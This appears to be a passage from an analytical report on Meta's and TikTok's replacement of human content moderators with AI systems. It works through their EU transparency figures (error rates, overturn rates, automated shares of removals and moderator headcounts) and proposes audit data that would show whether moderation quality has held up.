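These employees are well placed to see such failures, but they mostly see cases that have gone wrong, and they may have reasons to oppose the cuts. Their reports don't give an error rate. The article also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group can count only the cases it learns about. Its totals are also tiny compared with the 108.7 million Facebook accounts that Meta terminated in the EU in the first half of 2025.

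Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "on average" when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. It denied political bias and said users could appeal. The June coverage had included the same two percentages, so either the "latest tests" were the same tests or they produced identical results. In June, Meta was also telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results for one model may not hold for the other.

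### Why a 13% improvement can hide worse decisions

Decisions can improve on average while getting worse on hard cases, because most posts are easy. In this invented example, people and software each judge the same 10,000 posts.

| Posts | Number | Reviewers' mistakes | Software's mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 9,000 | 270 | 135 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 230 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 435 |

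The software makes 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers overall but 30% more on the hard posts. A platform would make 435 mistakes if the software handled every post and 365 if reviewers kept the hard ones. Meta's result is therefore consistent with a strong case for keeping people on hard posts. It is equally consistent with software that does better on both easy and hard posts, in which case the platform would make fewer mistakes by automating both.

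The meaning of the 13% also depends on which reviewers were in the comparison. Reviewers who had to decide in 30 seconds without seeing the conversation would be easier to outperform than specialists with the full context. If ordinary reviewers supplied the answers used for scoring, those answers may contain mistakes the reviewers all share.

In its 2025 report on Facebook, Meta gives an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for users' posts on Facebook it was higher in every EU language, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it also covers other things, such as the huge number of accounts that Meta terminates automatically and rarely restores.

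English was at 10.7%, between Romanian at 6.0% and Italian at 23.1%, so these rates don't show a simple divide between English and other languages. Meta warns that some restored posts had been removed correctly and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. A low rate may also mean that few users complained. The figures predate the 2026 announcement, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about the new systems.

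### TikTok's cuts

TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in 2025 and 2026. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, and that some of the dismissed workers are fighting the cuts. Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what gets past the algorithm, including terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.

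TikTok replies that software already handles most moderation. The company removed more than 188 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. But this doesn't address Ouazar's point, because the percentage covers only videos that TikTok found and removed. If people stopped removing videos and the software stayed the same, the automated share would rise to 100%.

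The quarterly figures are more informative. The first row comes from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, and the second from the company figures given at the start of this report.

| Quarter | Removed | By automation | Other removals | Later reinstated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87.0%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
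| Q1 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (96.7%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million (4.8%) |

Automated removals rose by about 25 million while other removals fell by almost 17 million, so the software seems to have taken over work from people. TikTok reinstated the same share of videos in both quarters, which is modest evidence that the extra automated removals were no less accurate than the ones they replaced. However, reinstatements don't include mistaken removals that nobody contested, and these figures don't cover violations that stayed up.

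The worldwide automated share also rose suspiciously fast. In the EU, where TikTok counts more kinds of content, the share barely moved, from 93.8% in the second half of 2025 to 94.1% in the first half of 2026. Automation may have spread there earlier, or TikTok may have changed what it counts as automated in its worldwide figures.

The number of TikTok moderators in the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today reports that the latest total was 64 higher than in the previous half-year, so the whole decline came before 2026. These figures may not include London staff.

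### The two companies' EU figures

The closest available figures for the two companies cover different periods and sometimes different things:

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share of removals | 81% of Facebook posts removed, first half of 2025 | 94.1%, first half of 2026 |
| Stated error rate | 4.1% of automated actions reversed, first half of 2025 | 2.4% of automated decisions not confirmed as correct, second half of 2025 |
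| EU moderators, first half of 2026 | About 5,900, for Facebook and Instagram | 3,738 |
| Removals reversed | 3.3% of removed Facebook posts, after complaints, first half of 2025 | 4.8% of removed videos worldwide, first quarter of 2026 |

TikTok's error rate comes from its statement, quoted by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". A platform could get such a figure by checking a random sample of decisions or by counting successful appeals, and the second method would miss many more errors. The lower rate therefore does not prove that TikTok's software is more accurate than Meta's.

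TikTok reported a recall of 0.938 for the same half-year, exactly the share of its enforcement that was automated. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out violations that nobody found, so it can't show that the software catches 94% of all violations.

Facebook's figures are more useful when broken down by rule. The percentages here are calculated from the counts in Meta's report for the first half of 2025.

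| Rule | Removed automatically | Complaints that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |

Spam made up almost half of all removals, and excluding it lowers the automated share from 81% to 66%. In 2025, people still made most removals for bullying and incitement, where the decision often depends on context, so those rows are worth tracking as language models take over more review.

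Complaints about nudity removals succeeded much more often than complaints about hate speech removals. The software may make more mistakes on nudity, but the second reviewer may also find those mistakes easier to recognise. On a contested hate speech post, a second reviewer may uphold the removal because the rule allows either answer.

Total staff numbers don't show how many reviewers work in each language. Meta's report lists 7,932 reviewers across the EU's official languages, but 5,199 of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, where its teams also cover content from around the world. Finnish had 22 reviewers, Estonian three, Maltese one and Irish none. Another 4,600 people worldwide reviewed material that doesn't depend on language, such as nudity. The later fall of about 1,800 could have come entirely from the Spanish and Portuguese teams, or it could have left several small languages with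 no reviewers.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified outside dispute body, overturned 70% of the platforms' decisions to leave up reported hate speech between April 2025 and March 2026. The share was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram and 61% for Facebook, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. People who take a dispute that far usually have a strong case, so these shares aren't estimates of overall error rates. They do show that the platforms' own complaint systems left uncorrected many clear mistakes, or at least disputed readings of the rules.

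### Which figures are comparable over time

TikTok removed 21.2 million items in the EU in the second half of 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and about 112 million a year later. These totals are not comparable because the later one included comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* explains. The automated shares for the last two half-years are probably comparable, because both came after that change.

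TikTok's reported accuracy also fell, from 99.1% for video and adverts only (Euronews, 2024) to 97.6%. If the two figures were comparable, the error rate would have nearly tripled, but the later one may cover comments and other content that is harder to judge.

Meta's EU headcounts are roughly comparable between reports if it kept the same definition, though only the counts for each language would show which languages lost reviewers. Its overturn rates are comparable for the same language and kind of content, as long as Meta keeps the same cut-off for counting reversals, which was one month after the reporting period in the 2025 report. Totals are harder to compare because Meta (2024) covered April to September and the 2025 report covered January to June.

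Other upcoming changes will also make new figures harder to compare with earlier ones. Meta said in its March 2026 integrity report that it would start using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. A change in reported prevalence could then come from the new labelling method instead of users' posts. Meta has also committed to simplifying reporting and appeals, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. Easier appeals should bring more complaints even if the software is no less accurate.

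User reports don't reliably show whether moderation has improved. Reports of hate speech on Facebook fell by about 19% and reports of bullying by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Better moderation could explain the drop, but so could people spending less time on Facebook or giving up on reporting.

The date of Meta's change is unclear. The Decoder says language models had replaced half of the review requests in 2025. In November 2026, Meta said it had begun experimenting with the more advanced systems "earlier this year", but its March post describes experiments in 2025. A comparison of 2025 with 2026 might therefore use a year when review was already half automated as its baseline.

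### Data that would separate the explanations

Fewer moderators and more automation could mean that Meta and TikTok now send people better-chosen cases, that software does the same work equally well for less money, or that quality has fallen where nobody is measuring it. Average error rates can't separate these explanations, but hard-case reach and errors on hard cases could:

| Measure | Better routing | Lower cost at equal quality | Hidden loss of quality |
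|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | Steady or falling | Steady | Steady or even falling |
| Hard-case reach | Steady or rising | May fall | Falls |
| Errors on hard cases | Fall | Steady | Rise |

To fill in this table, a platform would have to run the random audit described earlier before and after the change, using the same definition of a hard case, and publish the results for each rule and language.

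The platform should also publish reviewer hours by language, to show whether it reduced the cost of review. For appeals, it should state whether software or a person made the original decision and how much of the second review was automated. Otherwise, a falling reversal rate could mean only that one model's decisions match another's.

Meta probably has much of this information already. According to its 2025 report, it logs what new software would do before launch and has people check the software's accuracy on current content. It also regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and reviewers. Breaking those results down by language and difficulty would take far less work than collecting them did.

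Outside auditors could check the published results. The EU requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that makes these documents searchable. An auditor could test a platform's error rates without relying on user appeals by drawing a fresh sample from its records, including posts no reviewer had seen.
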